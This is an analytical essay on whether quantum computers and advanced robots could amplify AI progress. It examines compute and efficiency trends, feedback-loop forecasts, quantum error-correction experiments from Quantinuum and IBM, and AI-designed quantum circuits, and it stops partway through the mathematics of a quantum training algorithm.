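# Quantum computing and advanced robotics as amplifiers of AI progress

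## What drives AI progress and how another technology could speed it up

A quantum computer calculates with the states of quantum systems such as single ions or superconducting circuits. An advanced robot uses learned software to control its actions in the physical world. Most discussion linking either technology to AI is about how AI helps it. For example, neural networks help correct errors in quantum processors and steer robot arms. In a smaller literature, researchers argue for the reverse influence, that quantum computers and robots are amplifiers of AI. An amplifier here is a technology outside AI software that makes AI capability grow faster.

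A technology amplifies AI progress only if it increases an input to that progress. A quantum computer that finds a better battery material is useful, but it doesn't improve AI unless the material, or the money from it, goes into chips, data centres or training runs. Anyone who calls a technology an amplifier therefore has to say which input it would increase, and by how much.

### The inputs and their growth

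Developers train a large AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the training data. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. This estimate describes the largest training runs, which do not always produce the best models. Yafah Edelman and colleagues note in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

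Growth in training compute depends on chips, electric power and money. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise about 3.5x a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips rises about 1.49x. Together these give growth in training compute of roughly 5x a year, with higher spending contributing much more than better chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that, as of November 2026, Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5x a year, half the rate of training compute. If both trends held, the largest training run would use a share of new chips that doubled every year, which cannot continue for long. Construction time also limits growth, since a gigawatt-scale data centre, which draws about as much power as a million US homes, takes about two years to build.

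Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. When a better method lets developers reach the same capability with half the training compute, their existing chips can do the work of twice as many. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the amount of training computation by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The usual reference point for efficiency is a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found a gain of about 3x a year from 2012 to 2023. Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and benchmarks on a single scale to compare old and new systems, estimates about 6x a year by its main method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16x to 60x, but it measures something slightly different, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Imitating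 a larger model reduces the compute needed to catch up but doesn't make it easier to advance the frontier. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho himself guesses 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, and calls the evidence shoddy.

These estimates also treat efficiency as independent of compute, and it may not be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern language model and removed its improvements one at a time. All the changes they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain. They then compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9x at a modest level of performance to 29x at a better one. Extrapolating, they attribute 88% of the efficiency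 gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, both of which help only as compute grows. Ho points out that this extrapolation stretches across five orders of magnitude from experiments on tiny models. Still, if the result is even partly right, estimates that treat algorithmic progress as separate from compute growth count some of the same gains twice.

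Efficiency figures already include most of the effect of better data. Ho thinks better data explains the bulk of recent gains, as developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and often machine-written material aimed at the skills they want. Research labour, the work of the people and increasingly the AI systems who look for improvements, is just as hard to track separately. Epoch AI's dashboard gives no growth rate for data, research labour or power. There is some evidence of how much compute research uses. According to press reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went into experiments, and the rest went into final training runs and answering users.

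### One-off gains and lasting gains

A new technology might make training cheaper once, by some factor k, after which growth continues at its old pace, or it might raise the pace of growth. Popular accounts tend not to distinguish these two effects, which have very different consequences.

Suppose effective compute grows by a factor g each year. A one-off k-fold saving multiplies effective compute by k from that day on, so developers reach every later level sooner by

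Δt = ln k / ln g years.

Training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, so effective compute grows by a factor of g = 15 a year. At that rate, a 2x gain in effective compute from another technology would bring progress forward by ln 2 / ln 15 = 0.26 years, or about three months. A 10x gain would bring it forward by about ten months. Even a 100x gain, which would be an extraordinary result for any new kind of computer, would bring it forward by only 20 months, because effective compute is already growing so fast.

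The answer depends on g, and the uncertainty about efficiency carries straight over:

| Assumed yearly growth of effective compute | 2x saving | 10x saving | 100x saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x (efficiency gains come only from scaling up compute) | 5 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| 7.5x (training compute slows to 2.5x, efficiency 3x) | 4 months | 14 months | 27 months |
| 15x (training compute 5x, efficiency 3x) | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
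| 50x (training compute 5x, efficiency 10x) | 2 months | 7 months | 14 months |

The top row shows the extreme reading of Gundlach and colleagues, in which efficiency improves only because training runs get bigger. If that is right, capability depends only on physical compute, and extra compute brings progress forward by more time than the standard calculation suggests.

One-off gains of this size can happen without new physics. Edelman and colleagues roughly estimate that the techniques behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the compute in the first and largest phase of training.

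If cheaper chip production permanently raised the growth of training compute from 5x to 6x a year, the gain in the first year would be less than a month. The gain would take almost four years to match that of a one-off doubling of compute, and would keep growing after that. Because lasting gains start small, a forecast that stops at 2030 could understate them.

For some quantum algorithms, the distinction between a one-time gain and faster growth is less clear, because their advantage over classical methods grows with the size of the problem. If a quantum training method needed computation that rose only with the square root of the classical requirement, and classical jobs grew fivefold a year, the saving would grow by a factor of about 2.2 every year, a lasting rise in the growth rate. This is why quantum researchers often care more about how an algorithm's computation scales than about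 how much it needs today.

### Why speeding up one step helps so little

The sums above assume that a saving applies to all of effective compute. Most of the proposed routes touch one step in a longer process. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl framed for parallel computers, gives the overall speed-up S when a step that takes a share p of the total time becomes s times faster:

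S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a step accounts for 5% of the time, making it ten times faster gives an overall speedup of S = 1.047. Removing the step altogether, so that p/s falls to zero, gives 1/0.95 = 1.053, so the most that improving it can add is about 5%. By comparison, doubling the speed of a step that takes half the time adds 33%. If AI progress as a whole were 5% faster for four years, developers would end up about two and a half months ahead.

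OpenAI's use of compute in 2024 shows how the law might bite. A machine that accelerated only final training runs would have left the larger part of the company's computing, the experiments, as slow as before. (Shares of compute are not shares of time, so this is an illustration and no more.)

The law assumes a fixed amount of work, but people tend to do far more of a step once it takes almost no time or money. A chip maker with free, accurate simulations of materials would screen millions of candidates and perhaps make better choices about what to build. That is a way around the 5% ceiling, but someone still has to synthesise and test the best candidates. Phil Trammell similarly argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of automated researchers may progress only as fast as they can divide, coordinate and combine their work.

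### The case for quantum computers

*Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026), an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, is the fullest recent statement of the case that quantum computing could speed up AI progress. Maria Spiropulu is a physicist at Caltech and a cofounder of a quantum networking company, and Hartmut Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory. *How Quantum Computing Will Accelerate AI Progress* (shaanray, 2025), an opinion piece on the technology site HackerNoon, makes the case much more loosely, as is typical of the popular press.

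Both rest on the properties of the qubit, the quantum counterpart of the bit. A bit is either 0 or 1. The state of a qubit consists of two complex numbers called amplitudes, α for 0 and β for 1, with |α|² + |β|² = 1. When neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in superposition. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the superposition. A group of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for every possible string of n zeros and ones, so a full description of 50 qubits takes about 10¹⁵ numbers, and a single operation can change all of them at once. But measuring those qubits yields only 50 ordinary bits, and Spiropulu and Neven note that only a comparatively small number of bits can go into or come out of the machine. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce each other before the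 measurement, and researchers know how to arrange this only for certain problems. The common explanation, which shaanray repeats, is that qubits are 0 and 1 at the same time and so let a computer explore many possibilities at once, but this omits measurement, where most of the difficulty lies.

They nevertheless expect quantum hardware to relieve AI's growing demand for data and computing power in several ways. A proposed algorithm would train certain neural networks in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size, provided someone can build QRAM, a memory that a quantum computer can query in superposition. A method called quantum oracle sketching saves memory by feeding in classical data one sample at a time without storing it. Quantum links might also ease the traffic between distant data centres that train one model together. Finally, a quantum computer could serve as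 a programmable laboratory that produces accurate data about molecules and materials for ordinary AI models to learn from. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* suggests that a quantum computer may be the only feasible source of such data in large amounts.

An argument from physics underlies these. Information is always stored in some arrangement of matter, so the laws of physics determine which operations a computer can perform. Quantum mechanics permits more operations than classical computing uses, so Spiropulu and Neven conclude that the most advanced AI will eventually use quantum operations too. This is hard to fault as a claim about the distant future, but it gives very little indication of timing or cost, since an operation can be possible, and even powerful, and still be an expensive way to do a given job. They forecast that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by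 its hundredth birthday, which falls in the mid-2050s if one counts from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name.

They acknowledge that large-scale QRAM is "still aspirational". They also say "We don't know yet" whether the theoretical advantages of quantum machine learning will matter in practice, because machine learning advances by trial and error and no quantum computer is large enough to run the trials.

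In the HackerNoon piece, shaanray argues that companies now have credible plans for machines with millions of qubits, that future AI models will need machines of that size, and that quantum processors will speed up AI as graphics chips did, "sooner than expected". The comparison overstates the case for quantum computers, because graphics chips were already good at the matrix arithmetic that neural networks consist of, whereas shaanray names no quantum algorithm that would do the equivalent job. The promised "boost button" is for searches in biology, chemistry and materials. These are mostly uses of AI, so speeding them up would make AI systems more valuable without necessarily making the next system better.

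According to a policy paper from Mila, the Quebec AI institute, it is widely acknowledged that quantum devices could significantly accelerate AI development once they are advanced and scalable enough. But Google, Neven's employer, accepts in *The road to useful quantum computing applications* that nobody has yet run a complete quantum application with a conclusive advantage on a problem of real-world consequence.

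### Three feedback loops

The boldest claims about robots come from work on how AI might speed up its own development. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms and data, which produce better AI systems. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML, so each factory makes better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the chip factories, which increases the number of chips.

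Forethought expects automation to reach the software loop first, then chip research, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and the laboratories that would automate it can generate their own training data. Chip research depends on physical experiments and on specialist knowledge that passes from master to apprentice. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced slowly. The delays also get longer from one loop to the next. Training a new leading model takes about three months, bringing a new technology into a factory and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a factory takes years.

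A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because each doubling then comes faster than the last. Forethought puts the chance of this at about 50% for the software loop alone, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production is the slowest loop but gets the highest odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in robot design adds to that output. The same reasoning underlies the industrial explosion, the hypothesis that automated factories building more automated factories would make physical output grow ever faster. Forethought calls its estimates very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict.

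Quantum computing and robotics are both claimed to speed up AI progress by acting on the loops. The essay itself covers algorithms adapted to new hardware, data from physical experiments, basic materials science and robot-built factories. The quantum routes fit alongside these by analogy.

| Claimed route | Input it would raise | Loop | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster training on quantum computers | Algorithmic efficiency | Software | The algorithm needs hardware that does not yet exist |
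| Learning with very little memory | Algorithmic efficiency | Software | The same |
| Simulated materials | Chip performance | Chip technology | Moving a material from calculation to factory |
| Robot experience as training data | Data | Software | Collecting it in the physical world |
| Self-driving laboratories, where software chooses experiments and robots perform them | Research labour | Chip technology | Experiments, then changes to the factory |
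| Robots that build chips, data centres and more robots | Chips and power | Chip production | Construction |

Nearly every entry is among the slower parts of its loop. Forethought says the longest delays in the software loop are in adapting algorithms to new hardware and getting data from physical experiments. It judges both to be smaller drivers of progress than training new models and refining them afterwards. It also ranks basic materials science below chip design and ASML's research. These rankings are not based on measurements, and Forethought adds that AI progress may itself shorten the delays. At present speeds, though, the four years to late 2030 allow time for about sixteen rounds of training a new model, but fewer than two successive rounds of building a gigawatt data centre.

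## Quantum computers in late 2026

Faster training and learning with very little memory both need a quantum computer that can run millions of operations without a mistake, and no such machine exists yet. A physical qubit is one hardware unit of quantum information, such as an ion, an atom or a superconducting circuit. Heat, vibration and stray fields disturb qubits so easily that an operation on two of them fails roughly once in a thousand tries. The physicist John Preskill (2025) lists error rates of 8 in 10,000 for Quantinuum's ion machine Helios, 12 in 10,000 for superconducting chips from IBM and Google, and 46 in 10,000 for a machine with 448 neutral atoms run by Harvard, MIT and QuEra. At 8 in 10,000, a calculation makes its first mistake after about 1,250 operations on average, while calculations proposed for chemistry and code-breaking need hundreds of millions of operations.

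Most engineers don't expect physical qubits to improve by the required factor of 100,000 or more, so they combine many error-prone qubits into one reliable qubit.

### How error correction works

The simplest example uses ordinary bits, with each bit stored in three copies and read by majority vote. If each copy flips independently with probability p, the vote fails when at least two copies flip, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1% this is 0.03%, a large improvement. For p = 60% it is 65%, so the extra copies make an error more likely. Redundancy helps only when p is below a threshold, which is 50% for this scheme.

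Qubits don't allow this directly, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state and reading a qubit destroys its superposition. To get around both problems, the machine first encodes the information in several physical qubits, which together form one logical qubit. It does this by entangling them, or linking them so that the information is held in the relations among them rather than in any single qubit.

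The machine then checks the parity of small groups of these qubits, meaning whether each group contains an even or odd number of 1s. To avoid measuring any member directly, it lets an extra qubit interact with each one in turn and measures only the extra qubit. A flipped qubit changes the parity of every group it belongs to, so the checks can detect the error without revealing the logical information. A second set of checks catches phase errors, which do not occur in ordinary bits and change the sign of an amplitude.

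The checks are also made of operations that can fail, so one result is weak evidence. The machine therefore repeats the whole set of checks in rounds. A misread check usually gives an odd result for only one round, whereas a real error leaves a lasting change in the results. Each round takes many operations. In *Logical gate set tomography* (2026), an experiment on an older Quantinuum machine, a round took 50 two-qubit operations and 12 measurements.

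Finally, a decoder, which is a program on an ordinary computer, calculates which errors most probably produced the check results. The control software usually records the correction and accounts for it when interpreting later measurements, rather than applying it to the qubits.

A larger code survives more errors but also has more parts that can fail. Its strength is the code distance d. A code of distance d corrects any (d − 1)/2 physical errors, so distances 3, 5 and 7 correct one, two and three. If p is the physical error rate and p_th the threshold, the logical error rate p_L follows

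p_L ∝ (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2).

The exponent is the smallest number of physical errors that can cause a logical error. Raising d by two adds one to the exponent, which multiplies p_L by p/p_th. Researchers write Λ (lambda) for the inverse ratio, p_th/p. If physical errors occur at a tenth of the threshold rate, Λ is 10 and each increase of two in d cuts the logical error rate tenfold. If the physical error rate is above the threshold, Λ is less than 1 and a larger code makes the logical qubit worse.

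### What Quantinuum measured

In October 2026 Quantinuum claimed a world record for error correction. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, tested three sizes of code on Helios, which holds 98 barium ions and can bring any two of them together. The code places its data qubits, which carry the information, at the corners of the cells in a triangular honeycomb. Each cell supplies two checks on the four or six qubits around it, and a code of distance d needs (3d² + 1)/4 data qubits. In each run the team prepared a logical qubit in a known state, performed 20 rounds of checks, measured it and counted a failure if the decoded answer was wrong.

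| Code distance | Data qubits | Data and check qubits | Runs | Failures | Logical errors per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 per million |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 per million |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 per million |

A fit to the three error rates gives Λ = 12, with a 68% interval from 10 to 15. The measured rate fell 14-fold from distance 3 to distance 5 and about 8-fold from distance 5 to distance 7. The difference could be due to chance or to a benefit that shrinks as the code grows. The figure of five errors per million rounds is based on only three failures, so the true rate could easily be 3 or 9 per million. For comparison, Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* gives 772 errors per million rounds for Google's superconducting Willow chip in similar tests.

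Much of the improvement came from correcting leakage. Each ion stores its qubit in two energy levels but can slip into six others nearby, and a leaked ion spreads errors to the ions it interacts with. The team used laser pulses to return leaked ions to the two qubit levels while the machine was already cooling and moving ions, so this took no extra time. The pulses cut logical errors fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5, compared with using only an existing remedy in which data and check qubits repeatedly swap places.

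Storing a logical qubit is easier than computing with it. The team also ran chains of up to 209 random operations on pairs of logical qubits. The error rate per operation was 950 per million on bare ions, 700 per million at distance 3 and 70 per million at distance 5. The distance-3 code therefore reduced errors by only about a quarter, while a pair of distance-5 qubits could perform about 14,000 operations, on average, before an error. Helios has room for only one such pair. Two distance-7 logical qubits would need 146 ions, which is more than Helios has.

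At distance 5, operations had seven errors per 100,000, and storage had about four per 100,000 rounds. Press reports said operations were about ten times as error-prone as storage, but they compared operations at distance 5 with storage at distance 7.

All of these operations were Clifford gates, a family that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. To do anything an ordinary computer can't, a machine also needs a gate from outside this family, usually the T gate. Codes of this type have no direct way to perform a T gate, so the machine has to prepare a special "magic state" in extra qubits, use it up to carry out the gate, and then apply a correction that depends on a measurement. The decoder must therefore produce its result while the calculation is still running. Lavasani and colleagues did all their decoding afterwards, and they say that reliable magic states and live decoding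 still have to be demonstrated. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who was not involved, called the work impressive but cautioned that the low error rates may not hold for more complex operations (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

### From 98 ions to 100 logical qubits

Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion. The measured figures allow a check on this. Starting from five errors per million at distance 7, six more steps lead to distance 19. If each step divides the error rate by 12, the result is

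5 × 10⁻⁶ / 12⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹²,

or about two errors per trillion rounds. A code of distance 19 has (3 × 19² + 1)/4 = 271 data qubits, so 100 logical qubits need 27,100. This is close to the company's number, and one more step, to distance 21, would bring the error rate well below one in a trillion for 33,100.

The total is not very sensitive to Λ, and other assumptions matter more. If each step reduced errors by a factor of only 8, distance 19 would leave about 20 errors per trillion, and moving to distance 21 would remove most of those errors with 6,000 extra qubits.

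The count includes only data qubits. In the experiment, nearly half the ions were check qubits. At that proportion, 100 logical qubits would take about 54,000 ions. A machine with 30,000 ions would have to use each check ion for several groups in turn, slowing every round. Magic states need additional qubits.

The extrapolation also assumes that a machine 300 times larger will be as accurate as Helios. The experiment could not test this, because every run used between 73 and 78 ions regardless of the size of the code. To keep conditions equal, the team ran six copies of the smallest code side by side, two of the middle one and one of the largest. The team estimates that 36% of what limits Λ comes from errors that qubits pick up between operations, mostly in connection with moving the ions. A larger machine may have to move them further.

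Rare events could also invalidate the projection. The team observed 580,000 rounds at distance 7, too few to detect a fault that occurs once in ten million rounds and corrupts many ions together. The check results were correlated only between neighbouring rounds, which is encouraging, but the projected error rate is more than six orders of magnitude below the lowest rate the experiment could measure.

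Trapped ions still compare well with superconducting qubits, the main alternative. Quantinuum's representatives told Live Science that a superconducting machine would need around 900,000 physical qubits to provide the same number of logical ones. Quantinuum competes with the makers of superconducting machines, and its estimate assumes designs that they may improve.

### Detecting errors without correcting them

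A less demanding way to get accurate results from a small machine is to detect errors and discard the runs that contain them. In September, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reported that Quantinuum's team had stored two logical qubits in 20 ions on Helios. By discarding only the most doubtful 0.4% of runs, the team reached about nine errors per million rounds, though with a wide margin of uncertainty.

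On 30 July, IBM (2026) announced its best-known result of the year. It and the University of Chicago had run 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates on 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes, a job IBM called intractable for classical computers. IBM also described the method as error correction, but the machine did not correct any errors, and the result depends on discarding almost all of the output.

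*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which draws random samples from the output of a scrambled circuit. This task has no practical use but is very hard to imitate. In the current version of the experiment, 64 qubits carry the calculation and 12 more check for errors. Twelve check qubits are enough to detect an error but far too few to locate it. The team kept only the runs in which every check came out clean, about four in 10,000. In 14.5 minutes, roughly 3.6 million runs produced 1,389 usable samples.

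Discarding the runs that failed raised the fidelity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the machine's state matches the ideal one, by a factor of 131, to at least 0.349. It also made useful output 990 times slower. The team says the method cannot be scaled up indefinitely. A circuit with twice as many chances to fail would pass about (4 in 10,000)² of its runs, or one in several million, and the same chip would then produce about two samples an hour.

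These numbers differ from those IBM announced because the circuit has changed. In August, *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, 2026) reported a simulation of the July circuit that took 37 minutes on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. The simulation also confirmed that the quantum chip had performed as accurately as its operators had estimated. The July circuit's 70 qubits formed an open chain, and the amount of computation the method needed depended on the chain's layout, not on the number of T gates. The IBM and Chicago team responded by closing the chain into a ring, with 64 qubits and 314 T gates. Manabe, Gu and Pan judge this version to be beyond the practical reach of the exact methods they considered, and all three have joined the revised paper as co-authors.

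"Logical qubit" can therefore mean very different things. Quantinuum used 37 data qubits to make one logical qubit, while IBM used 76 physical qubits to make 64. *Scalable logical qubits* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which anyone reporting logical qubits should also explain how adding physical qubits would lower the error rate further. IBM could reduce its errors by adding more checks, but it would then have to discard even more runs.

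### Plans for 2028 and 2029

Manufacturers expect to have machines that correct errors throughout a calculation before the end of the decade. IBM plans to give customers access in 2029 to Starling, a machine with 200 error-corrected qubits that can run 100 million gates, according to its *The future of computing is quantum-centric* (2026). A successor called Blue Jay, due in 2033 or later, is designed to run a billion gates. Quantinuum expects to offer Apollo, which it describes as universal and fault-tolerant, by 2029. QuEra aims to offer a less accurate machine on Amazon's cloud in 2028, with more than 256 logical qubits and an error rate of one in a million, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Weekly Digest*.

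According to S&P Global (2026), IBM's Nighthawk processor runs circuits of 5,000 gates today, and a version due by the end of 2026 should run 7,500. Starling, due in three years, would run 100 million gates, 20,000 times today's figure. Ordinary refinement of chips could not deliver this increase. The plans are credible only because errors fall exponentially with code distance once the hardware is below the threshold, so a moderately larger code can be far more reliable. In the Helios figures for logical operations, each step up in code distance cuts the error rate by a factor of about 9. At that rate, reaching one error in 100 million operations would take distance 13, or 127 data qubits for each logical qubit. Nobody has yet built a pair of logical qubits at that distance.

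### How fast these machines calculate

Accuracy limits how long a calculation can be, while clock speed determines how much of it a machine gets done in a day. Quantum computers have extremely slow clock speeds. A superconducting chip completes a round of error checks in about a microsecond. Its qubits interact only with their neighbours, so in standard designs a logical two-qubit operation takes about as many rounds as the code distance, perhaps 20. Machines that move atoms or ions can perform the operation directly, but each round takes a millisecond or more. Lavasani and colleagues report decoding a round in 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds, which they say is ten times faster than Helios produces one. This implies that a round on Helios takes several milliseconds.

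An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second at the precision that AI training commonly uses, and newer chips perform several times as many. The quantum figures below are orders of magnitude for a single logical qubit.

| Hardware | One round of checks | Logical operations per second | H100 operations during one logical operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits | about 1 microsecond | about 50,000 | 20 billion |
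| Neutral atoms | 1 millisecond or more | up to about 1,000 | 1 trillion or more |
| Trapped ions | several milliseconds | a few hundred | several trillion |

The ion and atom figures assume one operation per round. Helios fitted seven between rounds in its benchmark, so real rates could be a few times higher. Running 100 logical qubits in parallel would shrink the shortfall by a factor of 100, but a superconducting machine would still be 200 million times slower than one H100. IBM's sampling experiment achieved a measured rate of about 3,700 encoded two-qubit operations a second across the whole chip, counting only the runs the team kept. Starling's longest planned calculations, at 100 million gates, equal the work an H100 does in a tenth of a microsecond.

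These comparisons count operations, but a quantum operation can accomplish far more than a multiplication. In the July sampling task, simulating what the quantum chip did in 15 minutes took 159 hours of H100 time, so matching its speed would have taken more than 600 H100s. But the researchers had designed that task to be easy for a quantum computer and hard for a classical one. For a job that H100s do well, such as training a neural network, a quantum algorithm would have to use hundreds of millions of times fewer steps to match a single H100.

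### How AI speeds up quantum computing

AI already helps people build quantum computers, and some of this help has reached working machines. In August QuEra (2026) announced that Anthropic's model Claude had written and tested the control program for a laser system in one of its computers. The program restores the lasers after a disturbance in seconds, while a specialist needs minutes. It succeeded in 695 of 700 timed trials covering seven kinds of fault and never falsely reported a recovery, according to The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process*. This saves expert time and might let customers run machines without a specialist on site, but it doesn't improve the qubits.

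Learned decoders affect error rates more directly. Lavasani and colleagues trained two neural networks to decode the Helios checks: a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, and a transformer. Both learned from simulated data because an ion machine is too slow to produce enough real examples. The team made the simulated noise four times stronger than the real noise so that failures would be common enough to learn from. They then applied the networks to the recorded hardware data without further training.

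The networks were fast but somewhat less accurate. At distance 5, they failed 37 and 29 times, compared with 17 for the best conventional decoder, and their values of Λ were 7 and 8 instead of 12. That conventional decoder is generally too slow for live use, but Frontier, another decoder that uses no machine learning, matched its accuracy and kept up with the machine while running on a laptop. Neural networks are therefore convenient on Helios but probably not essential.

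Superconducting machines produce rounds thousands of times faster, so they have more to gain from fast decoding. Lukin, Yelin and colleagues at Harvard described a neural decoder in an April preprint. According to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (2026), the decoder achieved error rates up to 17 times lower than existing decoders and ran thousands of times faster. A decoder's advantage varies with the code and the noise.

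The most striking claims concern the design of circuits, the sequences of gates that make up a quantum program. In October researchers from Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra published a preprint in which Claude Mythos 5 redesigned the circuits for eight tasks. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* describes the procedure. The researchers gave the model a plain-language description of each task, and it wrote a circuit as a Python program. A separate program tested the circuit and scored it by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of Toffoli gates. (A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Each one requires several T gates, so the number of Toffoli gates is a good measure of the resources a circuit needs.) The model then used the score to write a better version, with no human input between rounds.

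In seven of the eight tasks, the new circuits needed both fewer qubits and fewer gates than the best published designs. Reductions in the combined measure of qubits and gates ranged from a factor of 4.1 for a chemistry routine to over 9,100 for a decoder that forms part of a proposed optimisation algorithm. The decoder now needs 2,395 qubits instead of about 190,000. The eighth task was a step in elliptic curve calculations that matters for breaking encryption. After 53 hours of work, the new circuit for this step had 17 times fewer gates than the most compact earlier design, but 12% more qubits. According to the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, the gains came mainly from new ways of organising the calculation, such as reconstructing intermediate results when needed instead of storing them, and much less from trimming individual gates.

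None of these circuits has run on quantum hardware. All of the study's measurements came from ordinary computers, which can test such circuits by following their arithmetic one input at a time. Testing samples of inputs doesn't prove that every input works, and the score leaves out error correction, scheduling and the connections between qubits. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* points out that some earlier elliptic-curve designs used fewer gates than the one used as the baseline, but needed many more qubits. In another of the eight tasks, the model cut a reserve of temporary qubits from 665 to 19 by allowing about one calculation in 10,000 to fail.

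The smallest saving was in chemistry, where many groups had already spent years on the circuits. Large multiples may partly reflect how little work had gone into the earlier designs. Related projects report more modest gains. *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design* (2026) uses a similar procedure on a finance problem, and one of its circuits improves on the reference by a factor of 1.31. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026), competing agents cut three different measures of cost by 37%, 73% and up to 66%, and an exact checker certified every result.

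Testing on a classical computer also limits which circuits this kind of search can cover. Researchers at Google replaced the tests with mathematical proof. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), Gemini 4 agents write quantum programs together with proofs that each program is correct and uses the resources they claim. The software Lean checks the proofs. The agents can then work on programs too large for any present computer to test, and the researchers report tenfold improvements for some scientific applications. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) applies language models at a lower level, to the circuits that prepare and manipulate logical qubits without letting a single fault spread.

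Better circuits reduce what the hardware has to achieve. Estimates for simulating FeMoco, an iron-sulphur cluster in an enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, fell from about 50 trillion Toffoli gates in 2017 to about 340 million, mostly through eight years of work by many research groups. That is still more than three times the number of gates planned for Starling. Factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key, a standard test of code-breaking power, remains further off, even though *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes a language-model search that brought the estimate below a billion gates.

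Halving the number of logical qubits roughly halves the hardware, but cutting the number of gates shrinks it much less. A program with ten times fewer gates can tolerate an error rate per gate ten times higher, which at Λ = 12 lowers the required code distance by slightly less than one step. Going from distance 19 to distance 17 reduces the data qubits in each logical qubit by 20%, from 271 to 217. The larger benefit of cutting gates is speed, because the program finishes about ten times sooner.

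## The cost of training a neural network on a quantum computer

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the network fits the training data, and its gradient shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Every training step moves the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)).

Here θ is the list of d weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is a small number called the learning rate. Calculating the gradient takes time proportional to d, so T steps take time proportional to T × d.

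The best-developed proposal for training ordinary neural networks on a quantum computer is in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The proposed method's running time grows only with a power of log d, where d is the number of weights. If a model grew from a billion weights to a trillion, ordinary gradient descent would need a thousand times as much work per step, while log d would rise by a third. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026) have since estimated the method's total running time, including loading the data and reading out the answer, in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*.

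### Turning gradient descent into linear equations

Quantum operations are linear, which means they can add amplitudes and multiply them by constants but can't multiply one amplitude by another. Gradient descent is not linear, because the gradient usually contains products of weights. Liu and colleagues get around this in three stages.

They first approximate the update with a polynomial. For a network with a single weight u, a polynomial of degree two gives

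u(t+1) = f₀ + (1 + f₁)u(t) + f₂u(t)².

The constants f₀, f₁ and f₂ come from the first, second and third derivatives of the loss.

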